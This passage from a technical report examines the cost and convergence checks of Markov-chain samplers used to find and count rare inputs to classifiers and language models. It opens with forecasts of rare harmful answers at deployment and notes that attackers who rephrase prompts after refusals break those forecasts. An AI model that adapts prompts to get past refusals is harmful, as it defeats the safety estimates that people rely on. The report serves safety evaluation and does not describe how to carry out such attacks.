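Forecasts of the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries were made by fitting the ten worst queries in tests of 100 to 1,000. They were within a factor of ten of the truth 72 per cent of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some misses must have been large. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the fit to the ten worst queries. Underestimates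 are the more dangerous error here because they make a model look safer than it is.

The same harmful information can be worded in many ways, so one specific sentence is a poor stand-in for all harmful answers. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues therefore sampled 100 to 500 answers per query and checked them for a keyword. Their forecasts of whether the worst query's probability would exceed one half were right 75 per cent of the time.

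The line depends on only ten queries, so a different test set can give a noticeably different forecast. The largest deployments in the experiments were about a thousand times the size of the test, far below the billions of queries that a popular model receives. The method also assumes that the test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Attackers who adjust their prompts after each refusal break that assumption, and a search that optimises the prompt may then be more informative. Jones and colleagues note that such searches can find failures too rare ever to occur in use, and can miss common ones if they search the wrong kind of prompt or get stuck.

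## What does the sampling cost?

A Markov chain is worth running only if it finds the wanted inputs with less work than direct generation. The work depends on the computation per step, the number of steps per independent sample, the number of temperatures or output windows, and the time people spend rating the results. The first three multiply, so a sampler that uses little computation per step can still use a lot in total if it needs many steps.

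Papers on these methods report few running times, so the estimates for language models below are illustrative calculations unless a source is named. The calculations assume a model with 7 billion parameters and a processor that performs 10^14 operations a second, about a third of the peak rate of Nvidia's A100.

### What the gradient saves

A text of 25 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 has about 800,000 possible single-token changes. Running the model on one text, a *forward pass*, requires about 2 operations per parameter per token, or 3.5 × 10^11 in all, and takes 0.0035 seconds. Scoring every change with its own forward pass would take about 47 minutes for each step of the chain. Reusing the computation for the unchanged start of each text would save about half that time.

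A gradient gives approximate scores for all 800,000 changes at once. It takes one forward pass and one backward pass, which costs about the same again if the program computes gradients only for the input and not for the weights. The total is

4 × parameters × tokens = 4 × (7 × 10^9) × 25 = 7 × 10^11 operations,

or 0.007 seconds. Turning the gradient into 800,000 separate estimates adds only about 1 per cent. A step is then about 400,000 times faster than with exact scores.

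The acceptance rule also needs the score and gradient at the proposed text. Zhang and colleagues count two gradients and two evaluations of the model per step for their corrected sampler, and one gradient for the uncorrected sampler. A program that stores the results for the current text needs only one new forward and backward pass per step, whether or not the chain accepts the proposal. A million steps then take about two hours, and ten temperatures take about nineteen hours.

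A single chain would probably run more slowly than this, because the processor also has to read the weights from memory on every pass and, with only 25 tokens to work on, spends much of its time waiting for them. At two bytes per weight, the weights take up 14 gigabytes, which an A100 reads in about 0.007 seconds. The two passes in each step therefore take about 0.014 seconds, and a million steps take about four hours.

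Operation counts are even less reliable for small models. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) reports the time needed to generate 128 answers to a school maths problem on an A100. A model with 14 million parameters took about 4 seconds and one with 12 billion took about 36. The larger model has roughly 860 times as many parameters but took only about nine times as long.

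### Measured speed-ups

Grathwohl and colleagues compared their gradient sampler with ordinary Gibbs sampling, which redraws one coordinate at a time. A gradient step took 2.1 times as long as a Gibbs step. But when they trained networks on black-and-white images, Gibbs sampling needed 800 steps per training update to keep training stable, while the gradient sampler needed 40. Gibbs sampling therefore took about 9.5 times as long per training update.

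With grey-scale images the gap is wider, because redrawing one pixel exactly means running the network once for each of its 256 possible shades. The gradient sampler needs two evaluations whatever the number of shades. Grathwohl and colleagues estimate that training with Gibbs sampling, which they did not run, would have taken about 870 times as long.

On the digit classifier, Liu and colleagues ran plain Wang-Landau sampling for 60 million steps, which took about ten days and covered only logits from -55 to -53. The gradient version reached a logit of 18 within two rounds.

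The paper reports the plain walk's progress in steps and days but the gradient walk's progress in rounds, which have no fixed length. The reported counts still give a minimum number of steps, because each step adds at most 1 to the estimated entropy of one bin, so building a curve that falls by about 5,500 across 73 bins takes at least 200,000 steps. At about 70 steps a second, the plain walk would have needed nearly an hour for that many, and gradient steps are slower. The gradient walk may have taken hours or days, but it covered a range that the plain walk showed no sign of reaching.

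Seventy steps a second is also very slow for a network with two convolutional layers. A modern processor can classify many thousands of small images a second in large batches, but a chain supplies them one at a time.

### How many steps make one independent sample?

Neighbouring texts in a chain differ by a token or two, so a million steps yield far fewer than a million independent texts. If the chain needs about one mixing time to forget where it was, the costs compare as follows:

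| Method | Time per independent text | Independent texts in the time of a million chain steps |
|---|---|---|
| Direct generation | 0.0035 seconds | 2,000,000 |
| Chain with a mixing time of 100 steps | 0.7 seconds | 10,000 |
| Chain with a mixing time of 10,000 steps | 70 seconds | 100 |

Producing one independent text takes as much computing time as generating 200 texts directly with the faster chain, and 20,000 with the slower one. Direct generation is this fast only when the model writes many texts at once. The faster chain is therefore worthwhile if fewer than 1 in 200 of the model's ordinary outputs are the kind wanted, and the slower chain if fewer than 1 in 20,000 are.

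In the last section's example, 1,300 of 100,000 generated texts had a negative log-likelihood (NLL) between 3.0 and 3.1. Direct generation therefore finds one in about 77 attempts, which is more efficient than either chain. Only four texts, or one in 25,000, fell between 2.0 and 2.1. The faster chain would find such texts over a hundred times more efficiently than direct generation, and the slower chain only slightly more efficiently. This assumes that the chain spends all its time in the wanted bin, which favours the chain.

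Nobody knows the mixing time for a real language model in advance, and it can be much longer than 10,000 steps. Liu and colleagues made 50,000 pixel changes between saved images of digits, or about 64 for each of the 784 pixels. If they spaced all their images this way along one walk, collecting 200 from each of about 15 groups of logits would take 150 million changes, or 25 days at the plain walk's speed.

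Rejected proposals add to the number of steps. Du and colleagues found that a sampler like Gibbs-with-Gradients, which works well on images, had an acceptance rate near zero on their text problems. At an acceptance rate of one in a thousand, each accepted change to the text would take 7 seconds instead of 0.007.

A chain can avoid gradients by having the model rewrite the end of the text. If the model rewrites half the text on average, a step takes about a quarter of the operations of a gradient step. But the model generates tokens one at a time and loads all its weights for each. A single chain on 25 tokens would need about 0.09 seconds per step, six times as long as a gradient step when memory speed is the limit. Running many chains together could recover most of the advantage, because they would share each load of the weights.

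Proposing a new text at every step can work better than making small changes to the current one. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) uses Markov chains to generate text that obeys a formal grammar, such as the rules of a programming language. Of its three variants, the one that proposes a completely new text at every step converged in fewer steps than the two that build on the current text. Each of its steps generates more text, so the saving in computation is smaller than the saving in steps. The result probably depends on the target. Starting afresh works well if ordinary generation often produces acceptable texts, but it would almost never produce a text with an extremely low NLL.

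### How many temperatures?

Chains at neighbouring temperatures must produce overlapping outputs. In the last section's example, the NLL of the 25-token texts had a standard deviation of 0.5, which is 12.5 times the temperature of 0.04 that corresponds to the model's own distribution. Raising the temperature by 1/12.5, or 8 per cent, shifts the average NLL by about one standard deviation. At that spacing, neighbouring chains accept about half of their swaps.

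Ten temperatures is an optimistic assumption. For GPT-2 at 25 tokens, Liu and colleagues used temperatures from 0.01 to 0.056. If the ratio between neighbouring temperatures is the same throughout, covering this range in steps of 8 per cent takes about 23 temperatures. Steps of 16 per cent take about 13, but the chains then accept only about one swap in six.

At 100 tokens, Liu and colleagues used a much wider range of temperatures, from about 0.0003 to 0.05, and for the Llama models the range was 10^-6 to 1. They do not report how many temperatures they used. If they used ten, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, each temperature in the Llama runs would be 4.6 times the one below it.

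The Model-diff paper describes text sampling as the method's major bottleneck and reports that the processing afterwards takes only a few hours. Each model's output distribution can be reused in several comparisons, so comparing all 45 pairs among ten models takes only ten sampling runs. Each comparison then needs only forward passes through the other model. For 100,000 texts of 25 tokens, these take about six minutes with a 7-billion-parameter model.

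### Running chains side by side

Parallel tempering can run each temperature on its own processor, which cuts the example's nineteen hours to about two. One processor can instead run all the chains as a batch, so that each read of the weights serves every chain.

Splitting one long chain into many short ones helps less, because each chain needs its own burn-in. If burn-in takes 10,000 steps and the chains share a total of a million, ten chains use a tenth of the steps on burn-in, while a hundred chains use all of them and leave none for sampling. More processors can shorten the sampling that follows burn-in, but not the burn-in itself.

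Wang-Landau walks can run in parallel if each has its own window of outputs, and the windows also reduce the total work. A walk that moves at random between neighbouring bins needs roughly n² moves to cross n of them. Crossing the digit classifier's 73 bins takes about 5,300 moves, while crossing a window of eight bins takes about 64. But a narrow window can block the only route between two groups of inputs if that route passes through outputs outside the window.

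*Power-SMC* (2026) models the time needed to produce the next token for b texts at once as proportional to b/s(b), where s(b) is the gain in throughput from batching. If a batch of 28 has 14 times the throughput of a single text, producing the next token for the whole batch takes twice as long as for one text.

The paper uses this model to compare Metropolis-Hastings with *particle sampling*, which writes many texts in parallel, copying the promising ones and dropping the others as it goes. For a 1,000-token text written in ten blocks of 100 tokens, a Metropolis-Hastings sampler makes ten moves after each block, and each move rewrites half of the text so far on average. Including the initial 1,000 tokens, it generates 28,500 tokens, nearly all in sequence. Particle sampling with 28 texts of the same length generates 28,000 tokens, but in only 1,000 rounds. At the throughput above, it finishes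 about 14 times faster with almost the same amount of computation.

This reduces waiting time, but someone who needs thousands of samples could keep the processor just as busy by running 28 Metropolis-Hastings chains as a batch. Particle sampling also has a weakness, because after repeated copying, many of the final texts may share most of their words.

*Verbalized Particle Posterior* (2026) uses Metropolis-Hastings to search over hypotheses written in ordinary language, such as a description of the rule behind some data, rather than over a model's inputs. With Llama 3 70B on one Nvidia H100, a run of 20 optimisation steps took between 43 and 83 minutes, depending on the task. That was on average 14.7 times as long as a single run of the baseline method, and a particle version took 15.8 times as long. Each step involves far more than one forward and backward pass. At two to four minutes per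 step, a chain of a million steps would take at least four years.

### Longer texts and larger images

Longer inputs increase the computation in several ways. Each step takes four times as much computation with 100 tokens as with 25. If the sampler changes one randomly chosen token per step, it needs about 95 steps on average to reach every position in a 25-token text at least once, and about 520 for 100 tokens. The chains also need about twice as many temperatures over the same range, because the outputs of longer texts vary less around their average.

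Together these factors multiply the running time by about 43, from nineteen hours to about five weeks. Sampling will probably take longer than that, because the chain can reach every position once without having mixed, and mixing times can grow exponentially with length.

The discrete Langevin sampler can change many positions per step, and the computation for each proposal grows only in proportion to the length of the input. In principle it avoids the 5.4-fold increase in steps, but this advantage may last only through the start of a run. After that, Du and colleagues' version changed at most one token per step.

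Input size grows faster for images than for texts. A standard 224 by 224 colour photograph has 150,528 values, 192 times as many as an image of a handwritten digit. Changing each value as often as Liu and colleagues did between saved images would take 9.6 million changes for each saved photograph. Liu and colleagues name ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, as a goal for future samplers.

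### The people who rate the samples

Rating takes little time for one model and a narrow range of outputs. An NLL range from 2.0 to 4.0 has 20 bins of width 0.1. At 30 texts per bin, as in OmniInput, a person has to rate 600 texts. At 20 seconds each, this takes a little over three hours. Halving the random error in each bin requires four times as many ratings, or about 13 hours.

For short texts, the rating can cost more than the computing. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* prices about 81,000 A100-hours at a little over $112,000, or roughly $1.40 an hour. At that rate, the nineteen hours in the example would cost about $27, while three hours and twenty minutes of rating at $20 an hour would cost $67. At 100 tokens, the computing would cost more than the rating, because five weeks of computing would cost nearly $1,200 and the number of ratings grows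 only with the number of bins.

A chain that mixes slowly also wastes the raters' time. Thirty variations on one sentence take nearly as long to rate as thirty unrelated texts, but the researcher learns little more from them than from one variation.

### Who can run these samplers?

Gradient-based samplers need the model's weights, or at least an interface that returns gradients with respect to the input. Commercial interfaces to language models normally return only text, sometimes with the probabilities of a few tokens. Outside researchers therefore cannot use these samplers on a closed model unless its developers give them special access.

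An interface that returned the probability of any submitted text would be enough for the acceptance rule but would not help to choose good proposals. Du and colleagues expect that purely random changes would almost never be accepted, and scoring every possible change would take 800,000 queries per step. Proposals could instead come from a separate model trained to fill in masked words. Du and colleagues note that such proposals can work well without gradients when the model under study is also a masked language model, but they see no equally obvious choice for models that write from left to right.

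Dorman and colleagues' chain for readability could work through an interface that returns only text, if users can submit a partly written answer for the model to continue. OmniInput and Model-diff need the model's probabilities to compute the NLL, so neither could run on text alone.

Searching with gradients also requires an output that changes smoothly when the numbers representing the input change slightly, as a logit or an NLL does. A count of forbidden words or a person's verdict doesn't change this way, so a researcher who wants to use gradients has to train a second network to predict it. The sampler then searches for inputs that this network scores highly, including any that it scores highly by mistake.

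## How can one check that the sampler has covered the input space?

The computing time described in the last section produces useful counts only if the chain visits every important kind of input. If it misses most of them, its outputs still look steady and its histogram still looks smooth, so neither reveals the problem. Researchers can test the sampler on a problem with a known answer, or check the chains themselves for signs that they have missed inputs.

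### Small cases with an exact answer

The main published evidence that these samplers work comes from problems small enough to enumerate. Liu and colleagues ran their smallest digit classifier on all 2^25 black-and-white images and compared the true entropy curve with the one from Gradient Wang-Landau. After they matched the heights of the two peaks, the curves agreed almost exactly. Matching the peaks removes the unknown constant, so this tests only the shape of the curve. They also used this small problem to choose most of the sampler's settings, so it is a weaker test than a fresh problem would be.

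For language models, Liu and colleagues trained two small GPT-2 models to write eight digits whose sum is divisible by 30. About 3.8 million of the 10^8 possible sequences satisfy this rule. Model-diff's four counts, in the same order as before, were:

| | Sampled | True |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement of B with A | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Agreement of B with A | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Agreement of A with B | 0.55 | 0.56 |
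| Disagreement of A with B | 0.75 | 0.73 |

The largest error is about 4 per cent. OmniInput, by Liu and colleagues, reports similarly close matches for each bin's count and average rating with a model trained on the same rule.

Such a test can expose a wrong sign in the reweighting or a missing term in the acceptance rule, but it is poor evidence that a chain mixes on a far larger space. With 2^25 images, S cannot differ by more than ln 2^25, or 17.3, between any two non-empty bins. On full-size digit images, the sampler had to follow a drop in S of thousands. A small space is also easier to cross, because any sequence of eight digits can become any other in at most eight changes.

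The digit test could have failed to detect a region that the sampler missed. Among the valid sequences, 3,735,720 have a sum of 30, 50,100 have a sum of 60, and one has a sum of 0. Changing one digit alters the sum by at most 9, so a chain that changes one digit at a time needs at least four changes to get from a sum of 30 to a sum of 60. The sequences in between break the rule, so the models should assign them low probability. A chain that never got from 30 to 60 would miss 1.3 per cent of the valid sequences. That would probably shift the ratios by a few hundredths at most, about as much as the errors in the table. Counting the sampled sequences with a sum of 60 separately would show whether the chain reached them.

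*Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo* (Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams, 2015) gives the same general warning that performance on small instances may not reflect performance on hard ones.

Brute-force sampling allows tests on larger input spaces than enumeration does. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* used 2^32 random prompts to get reference values for sets of prompts far too large to list. These values are noisy for rare outputs, since an output with probability 10^-9 should appear only about four times. Wu and Hilton developed their methods on four kinds of prompt and finalised them before testing on the other four, a precaution that the digit-classifier study lacked.

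Their scoring rule also suits the problem of missed regions, because it penalizes underestimates more than overestimates. If p is the true probability of an output and q the estimate, the penalty is p/q - ln(p/q) - 1, which is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. A sampler that misses some of the prompts that cause an output tends to underestimate its probability, which is the more worrying error.

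### Correlation within a chain

On a large space there is no exact answer to compare with, so researchers turn to the record of the chain. *Autocorrelation* is the correlation between the chain's output at one step and its output k steps later, written r_k. If it falls slowly with k, the chain moves slowly. The *effective sample size* converts this into the number of independent draws that would estimate an average equally well:

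effective sample size = M / (1 + 2r_1 + 2r_2 + ...),

where M is the number of steps. If the correlation falls by a factor of 0.999 per step, the denominator is 1,999, and a million steps are worth about 500 independent draws. At 0.9999 per step, they are worth about 50. Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, recommend an effective sample size above 400, mainly because smaller samples do not give stable estimates of the error itself.

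The number applies only to the quantity used to compute it. Replacing just the word "draw" with "place" can change a text's negative log-likelihood (NLL), so the NLL may look almost independent from step to step even though the chain has barely moved. One could also track the share of positions at which two texts have the same token, or the share of digits and punctuation marks.

Counting distinct texts is a poor way to check coverage, because near-duplicates are counted separately. Liu and colleagues had between 280 and 860 different texts per bin for GPT-2 small at 100 tokens, but the three nearly identical "Katotas" texts from the same model would count as three different texts.

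### Four chains that agree and are wrong

A single chain can't reveal a region it has never visited, so the usual advice is to run several and compare them. The standard measure is *R-hat*. In the version that Vehtari and colleagues start from, one cuts each chain in half, which also catches a chain that is still drifting. If V is the variance of the half-chains' averages and W is the average variance within a half-chain, then for long chains

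R-hat ≈ √(1 + V/W).

When all the chains sample the same distribution, V is close to zero and R-hat is close to 1. Vehtari and colleagues recommend running at least four chains and using the results only if R-hat is below 1.01. They found that chains could meet the older limit of 1.1 long before converging.

Suppose 30 per cent of the texts in some NLL range are recipes and 70 per cent are news reports. A sampler should visit all of them equally often, but changing a recipe into a news report word by word produces nonsense along the way, which the sampler almost never accepts. The NLL averages 3.5 for the recipes and 3.9 for the news reports, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each group, so the true average is 0.3 × 3.5 + 0.7 × 3.9 = 3.78.

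Four chains start from the same recipe and run until each has an effective sample size of 400. Their averages will be within about 0.02 of 3.50, R-hat will be about 1.00, and the estimated share of news reports will be zero in every chain. This agreement shows that the procedure is repeatable, but not that the chains have covered the texts. Longer runs would only bring the averages closer to the same wrong value.

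If one of the four chains starts from a news report instead, R-hat rises to about 1.36. Vehtari and colleagues point out that when regions are well separated, an estimate of effective sample size that compares the chains is close to the number of regions found. Here it would be about two, although each chain on its own appears to supply 400 draws.

Starting chains from different points helps only if some of those points lead to the missing region. If one random start in ten ends up among the news reports, four chains will all miss them 66 per cent of the time, and it takes 22 chains to bring this down to 10 per cent. The share of starts that lead to a region can also be much smaller than the region's share of the texts.

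R-hat also depends on the quantity being compared. If the news reports had the same average NLL and the same spread as the recipes, R-hat for the NLL would stay at 1.00 even with some chains in one group and some in the other. The classic version also misses differences in spread. In one of Vehtari and colleagues' simulations, one of four chains had only a third of the variance of the others, and R-hat stayed well below 1.1 in all 1,000 repetitions. Their improved version uses ranks and also compares distances from the median, so it detects the difference. Differences in spread matter for counting because a chain that never reaches the rare outputs has too small a spread. Vehtari and colleagues recommend checking the tails separately for the same reason.

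Model-diff's digit test shows that a small spread can be misleading. Liu and colleagues report the second number in the ratio as 0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.00 over two runs, but the true value is 0.72. The error is too small to matter here, but it is known only from the enumeration. For the real models, there is no true value to check the estimate against.

### Swaps, round trips and flat histograms

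Parallel tempering offers two further measurements. One is the *swap rate*, the share of proposed exchanges between neighbouring temperatures that the chains accept. A rate near zero suggests that the temperatures are too far apart. A high rate is less informative because the swap rule uses only the scores, so chains that are all sampling recipes still swap readily.

Counting *round trips* is a more demanding check. A text completes a round trip when it travels from the coldest temperature to the hottest and back, while the chains continue to change it. With ten temperatures and a swap rate of 50 per cent, a text that tries the neighbour above or below at random needs about 360 attempts per round trip. If the chains attempt a swap every 100 steps, each text should make about 28 round trips in a million steps. If the texts make only one or two, something is blocking movement between certain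 temperatures, even if every swap rate looks acceptable.

Round trips free a stuck text only if the hottest chain can move between very different texts. For 25-token texts from GPT-2, Model-diff's highest temperature was 0.056, while the model's own distribution corresponds to 0.04. At 0.056 the target is the model's probability raised to the power 0.71, so even the hottest chain strongly favours likely text over nonsense and would probably have difficulty turning a recipe into a news report. For the Llama models the highest temperature was 1, where the preference for likely text almost disappears.

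Wang-Landau sampling has its own test, *histogram flatness*, but it can't detect outputs that the walk has missed. Suppose a walk has made 90, 100 and 110 visits to the bins at logits of -55, -54 and -53. It would pass both Wang and Landau's 80 per cent rule and the looser rule used for the digit classifier, although the gradient-based walk later found about 70 more bins. A walk that visited only three images, one in each bin, could produce the same histogram.

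No diagnostic of this kind can guarantee convergence. *The Computational Complexity of Estimating Convergence Time* (2010) gives the example of a chain on 2^100 states that may mix in 1,000 steps or in 2^50, where nobody may know which. The paper proves that telling whether a chain is close to its target distribution at a given time is computationally hard in general, even with a known upper limit on its mixing time. A particular chain may still be easy to check, but no efficient test works for every chain unless standard assumptions about computation are wrong.

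### Starting from real inputs

A more powerful test uses information from outside the sampler. A researcher who wants to sample texts in some NLL range can collect real sentences that fall in the range, start half the chains from them and half from random tokens, and compare the results. In the example, this would probably have put some chains among the news reports.

One should compare where chains from real digits and chains from static end up. It is a warning sign if the two groups settle on different kinds of image. A chain that starts from a real handwritten 1 may move into noisy images and never return, which is correct behaviour if nearly all images with the same logit are noisy, as the samples suggest.

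Gradient Wang-Landau starts each round from a test image, so it begins in a region that random changes would hardly ever find. But Liu and colleagues do not compare walks from different starts, so the real images help the sampler but do not test its coverage. Starting from real data also can't reveal strange regions that contain no natural input, and finding those regions is a large part of the reason for sampling.

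### Planting inputs that the sampler should find

One can also test the sampler on a planted group of inputs whose size is known. For example, a small program around a language model could lower the reported NLL by 0.5 for each of the first four tokens that matches a chosen four-token phrase. In a 25-token text that begins with the whole phrase, the other 21 tokens are free, so there are exactly 50,257^21 such texts. The sampler should find some of them and correctly estimate their number relative to the rest.

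A planted phrase is easier to find if each matching token lowers the NLL, because a gradient can then lead the chain to it one token at a time. If only the complete four-token phrase has an effect, a random proposal would hit it about once in 6 × 10^18 attempts, and no sampler of this kind would succeed. A useful test would increase the number of tokens that must match at once until the sampler fails. Success with a given number shows that the sampler can find regions of that difficulty, but a real model's rare behaviour may be harder to reach.

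The digit rule could serve as a planted answer on a larger scale. There are 10^25 sequences of 25 digits, too many to enumerate, but it is easy to count those whose sum is divisible by 30 by adding the digits one at a time and tracking how many sequences leave each of the 30 possible remainders. There are about 3.3 × 10^23. A model that had learned the rule on longer sequences would give these a low NLL and most others a high one, so the sampler's count could be checked against a nearly exact value. This would test the sampler at a size between 10^8 sequences and the 3 × 10^117 of real GPT-2 texts.

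### Direct generation and known totals

With a language model, though not with a classifier, one can compare the chain's texts in each bin with a reference from weighted direct generation. In the earlier example, 1,300 of the 100,000 generated texts fell in the bin from 3.0 to 3.1. Suppose that, after weighting, a tenth of the texts in that bin are news reports, but none of the chain's 300 texts from the bin are. With 300 independent draws, the chance of this would be about 2 × 10^-14, so either the chain has missed the news reports or its texts are far from independent.

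Du and colleagues ran a simple form of this test when they compared average scores with those of generated texts. The test doesn't work for texts the model almost never writes, which are also the texts for which a chain is most useful. Still, if a chain fails on common texts, there is little reason to trust it on rare ones.

An even simpler check is to compare the sampler's estimates with the size of the input space. This check exposed the impossible factor of e^5500 for the digit classifier. For a language model, the number of texts with a low NLL has a tighter limit. Every text of N tokens with an NLL of at most z has a probability of at least exp(-Nz), and these probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so there are at most exp(Nz) such texts. For 25 tokens and an NLL of at most 4, the limit is e^100, far below the e^271 possible sequences.

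Breaking one of these limits proves that something is wrong, but a sampler can stay within them and still miss most of the input space. If it missed 99.9 per cent of the possible digit images, the natural logarithm of the total would fall by only 6.9 from 4,347.

### Bounds on the normalising constant

The partition function Z, the sum of exp(f(x)/T) over all inputs, can provide a stricter test. A sampler that misses regions usually underestimates Z. *Bidirectional Monte Carlo*, which Grosse and colleagues introduced, adds an estimate that tends to be too high, so that the true value lies between the two.

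The lower estimate comes from *annealed importance sampling*. It starts with an input drawn uniformly at random, which corresponds to infinite temperature, and lowers the temperature in stages. At each stage it multiplies a running weight by exp(f(x) × the increase in 1/T), then moves the input with a Markov chain at the new temperature. The average weight times the number of inputs is an unbiased estimate of Z. The logarithm of this estimate is on average below log Z, because the logarithm is concave.

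The upper estimate comes from running the same stages backwards, starting from an exact sample of the final target. This gives an unbiased estimate of 1/Z, so the resulting estimate of ln Z is too high on average.

For the four switches at T = 1, ln Z is 4 ln(1 + e), or 5.25. With a single stage, the lower bound is ln 16 plus the average number of switches on in a uniform draw, or 2.77 + 2 = 4.77. The upper bound uses the average under the target instead, giving 2.77 + 2.92 = 5.70. With ten equal stages and chains that mix fully at each stage, the gap between the bounds shrinks from 0.92 to 0.09.

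If the forward runs practically always miss a region that accounts for 99 per cent of Z, their estimate of ln Z will be at least 4.6 too low. The backward runs start in that region 99 times out of 100, so the gap between the two estimates stays wide. Grosse and colleagues show that this gap also limits how far the samples' distribution can be from the target. By a standard inequality, a true gap of 0.02 means that the probability of sampling from any given set of inputs is within 10 percentage points of that set's target probability.

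Exact samples are hard to get. In the statistical models that Grosse and colleagues study, one can choose hidden values at random and then simulate data from them, which makes the chosen values an exact sample from the distribution of hidden values given the data. For real data they knew of no accurate upper bound, and a trained digit classifier has the same problem, because a test image is not a random draw from exp(f(x)/T). Taking the starting sample from the chain under test would defeat the purpose, because both directions could stay among the recipes and give two estimates that agree closely but are both too low. Agreement between different algorithms isn't proof either. Grosse and colleagues report that very different algorithms have given nearly the same wrong value with high confidence.

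Coverage is easier to check for language models, because generating text directly gives exact samples from the model's own distribution. Z is also known for this distribution: the probabilities of all texts sum to 1, so ln Z is 0. Annealing from random tokens to the model's distribution should therefore give an estimate of ln Z close to 0. An average estimate of -30 would show that the sampler falls far short, but not whether it missed whole regions or moved too slowly.

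*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) extends the bounds to other targets, such as the model's texts weighted by a score for some property. It uses particle sampling with K texts, each of which gets a weight w after every token. Both bounds use the same quantity:

average of ln Π_t [(1/K) Σ_i w_t,i] in ordinary runs ≤ ln Z ≤ average of the same quantity in runs that include an exact sample.

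If one in 1,000 generated texts has a required property, discarding the others leaves one exact sample per 1,000 texts. When the model almost never produces a text with the property, this method yields no exact samples and therefore no upper bound.

### Which checks did the published studies report?

The OmniInput paper describes sampling as "transparent with convergence estimates" but gives no such estimates. The table covers OmniInput and the other two studies that count inputs.

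| Check | Gradient Wang-Landau | OmniInput | Model-diff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enumeration of a small case | 2^25 images | 10^8 sequences | 10^8 sequences |
| Autocorrelation or effective sample size | No, but images 50,000 changes apart | No | No |
| R-hat between chains | No | No | No, only the spread between runs |
| Swap rates or round trips | Does not apply | No | No |
| Flat histogram | Yes, with a loose rule | Does not apply | Does not apply |
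| Comparison of real and random starts | No | No | No |
| Planted inputs in a large space | No | No | No |
| Comparison with direct generation | Does not apply | No | No |
| Known total or size limit | No, and one ratio breaks the limit | No | No |
| Bounds on the normalising constant | No | No | No |

Some of the missing figures would take little extra work to produce. Anyone who has saved the chains can compute the autocorrelation and the swap rates without further sampling. Generating 100,000 texts of 25 tokens with a 7-billion-parameter model takes about six minutes at the speed assumed in the last section.

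## Which conclusions does a weak sampler undermine?

The studies that count inputs report few of the checks in the last section, so nobody can say how much of the input space their chains covered. Poor coverage hardly matters for some conclusions. If a chain finds an image without a digit that the classifier confidently labels as a 1, anyone can confirm the label by running the classifier on that image, even if the chain mixed badly. Coverage matters more for claims about what most images with that logit look like, because no single image can confirm them.

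The table lists the main kinds of claim, starting with the one that requires the least coverage. The last column shows which claims would change if some inputs were weighted more heavily than others, a choice the researcher makes before sampling.

| Claim | What it needs | Example | Changes with the weighting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An input with this output exists | One input, checked by running the model | An image without a digit has the logit of a real 1 | No |
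| Inputs of this kind are typical | Samples from every large group of inputs in the bin | Most "reviews" with a logit of 7 are jumbled words | Yes |
| This kind is e^k times commoner than that one | The same for both kinds, and the right scale between them | Images at a logit of -55 outnumber those at -20 by e^2000 | Yes |
| The precision is p | Typical samples, correct counts and enough ratings | Llama has higher precision than Llama 2 | Yes |
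| Model B has more such inputs than model A | Correct counts for both models on a common scale | GPT-2 medium has 30 times as many texts in the range as GPT-2 small | Yes |
| No such input exists | A complete search or a proof | No plausible digit is equally likely to be a 0 and a 7 for the classifier | No |

### What one example can establish

A verified example can refute a general claim. One sampled image that gets a high logit but isn't a digit disproves the claim that the digit classifier gives high logits only to digits. A weak sampler finds fewer such counterexamples, but those it finds are just as valid.

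A text sampler may split a string into tokens in a way that the model's own tokenizer never would, so the example may be an input that no user can type. Converting the tokens to a string and back before running the model prevents this.

Extreme values found by a weak sampler also remain valid if read as lower limits. In Model-diff's comparison at 25 tokens, GPT-2 medium gave one text an NLL 3.95 higher than GPT-2 small did, so the largest difference in that direction is at least 3.95.

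### Realistic samples from chains that never converged

Samples that look right are not enough reason to trust a chain, as experience with energy-based models shows. These models are networks that assign a score to every image. To train one, researchers repeatedly sample images from the model's current distribution, then adjust the network to raise the scores of real images and lower the scores of the sampled ones. In theory the chain should converge before every adjustment, but that takes far too long, so people often start it from random noise and run it only briefly.

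In *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models* (2019), Nijkamp and colleagues found that such short chains can produce realistic images without converging. But the scores the network learns this way do not describe the data. On two-dimensional toy problems, which can be plotted in full, the points from the short chains matched the true distribution, but the distribution defined by the learned scores did not. Networks trained with convergent chains learned scores that closely matched the true distribution.

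They also explain how this happens. When the chain starts from noise and adds little randomness of its own, training adjusts the strength of the network's gradient until the chain's fixed number of steps covers roughly the average distance from a noise image to a real one. The chain then moves from noise to image in an almost straight line. The network learns to turn noise into a picture in, say, 100 steps, but training does not determine where the chain would be after 10,000. Nijkamp and colleagues report that the samples never reach the steady state and that mixing is not possible.

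*Learning Non-Convergent Non-Persistent Short-Run MCMC Toward Energy-Based Model* (2019) makes use of this by discarding the learned scores and keeping only the short chain as an image generator. Blending two noise images and running the chain from each blend gives a series of faces that change gradually from one to the other. This is a sensible way to make pictures, but it would be useless for counting, because reweighting divides out the target exp(f(x)/T) and these chains follow some other distribution.

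In the last section's example of recipes and news reports, recipes made up 30 per cent of the texts in some NLL range. If short chains started from random tokens ended at a recipe half the time, recipes would make up 50 per cent of the sample, even though every text in it could be a good recipe or news report. Reweighting can't correct the share of recipes among texts with the same NLL, because the weights depend only on NLL.

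Nijkamp and colleagues trained their networks together with the short chain, so the two had adapted to each other. Ordinary classifiers and language models are not trained with a sampler, so their samples need not be misleading in the same way. The finding applies most directly to the energy-based ResNet in the early OmniInput paper, whose training also used generated images. Its samples were digits with little variety in the noise. They may show what its training chain used to produce rather than what most images with a high logit have in common.

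### A gap that is too large to be true

Earlier sections mentioned that Liu and colleagues arrived at an impossible factor, e^5500, for how much commoner images are at the digit classifier's peak, near a logit of -55, than at 18. The check is worth setting out because it applies to any estimate of this kind. The arithmetic is original to this report, and it concerns the preprint, where the factor appears:

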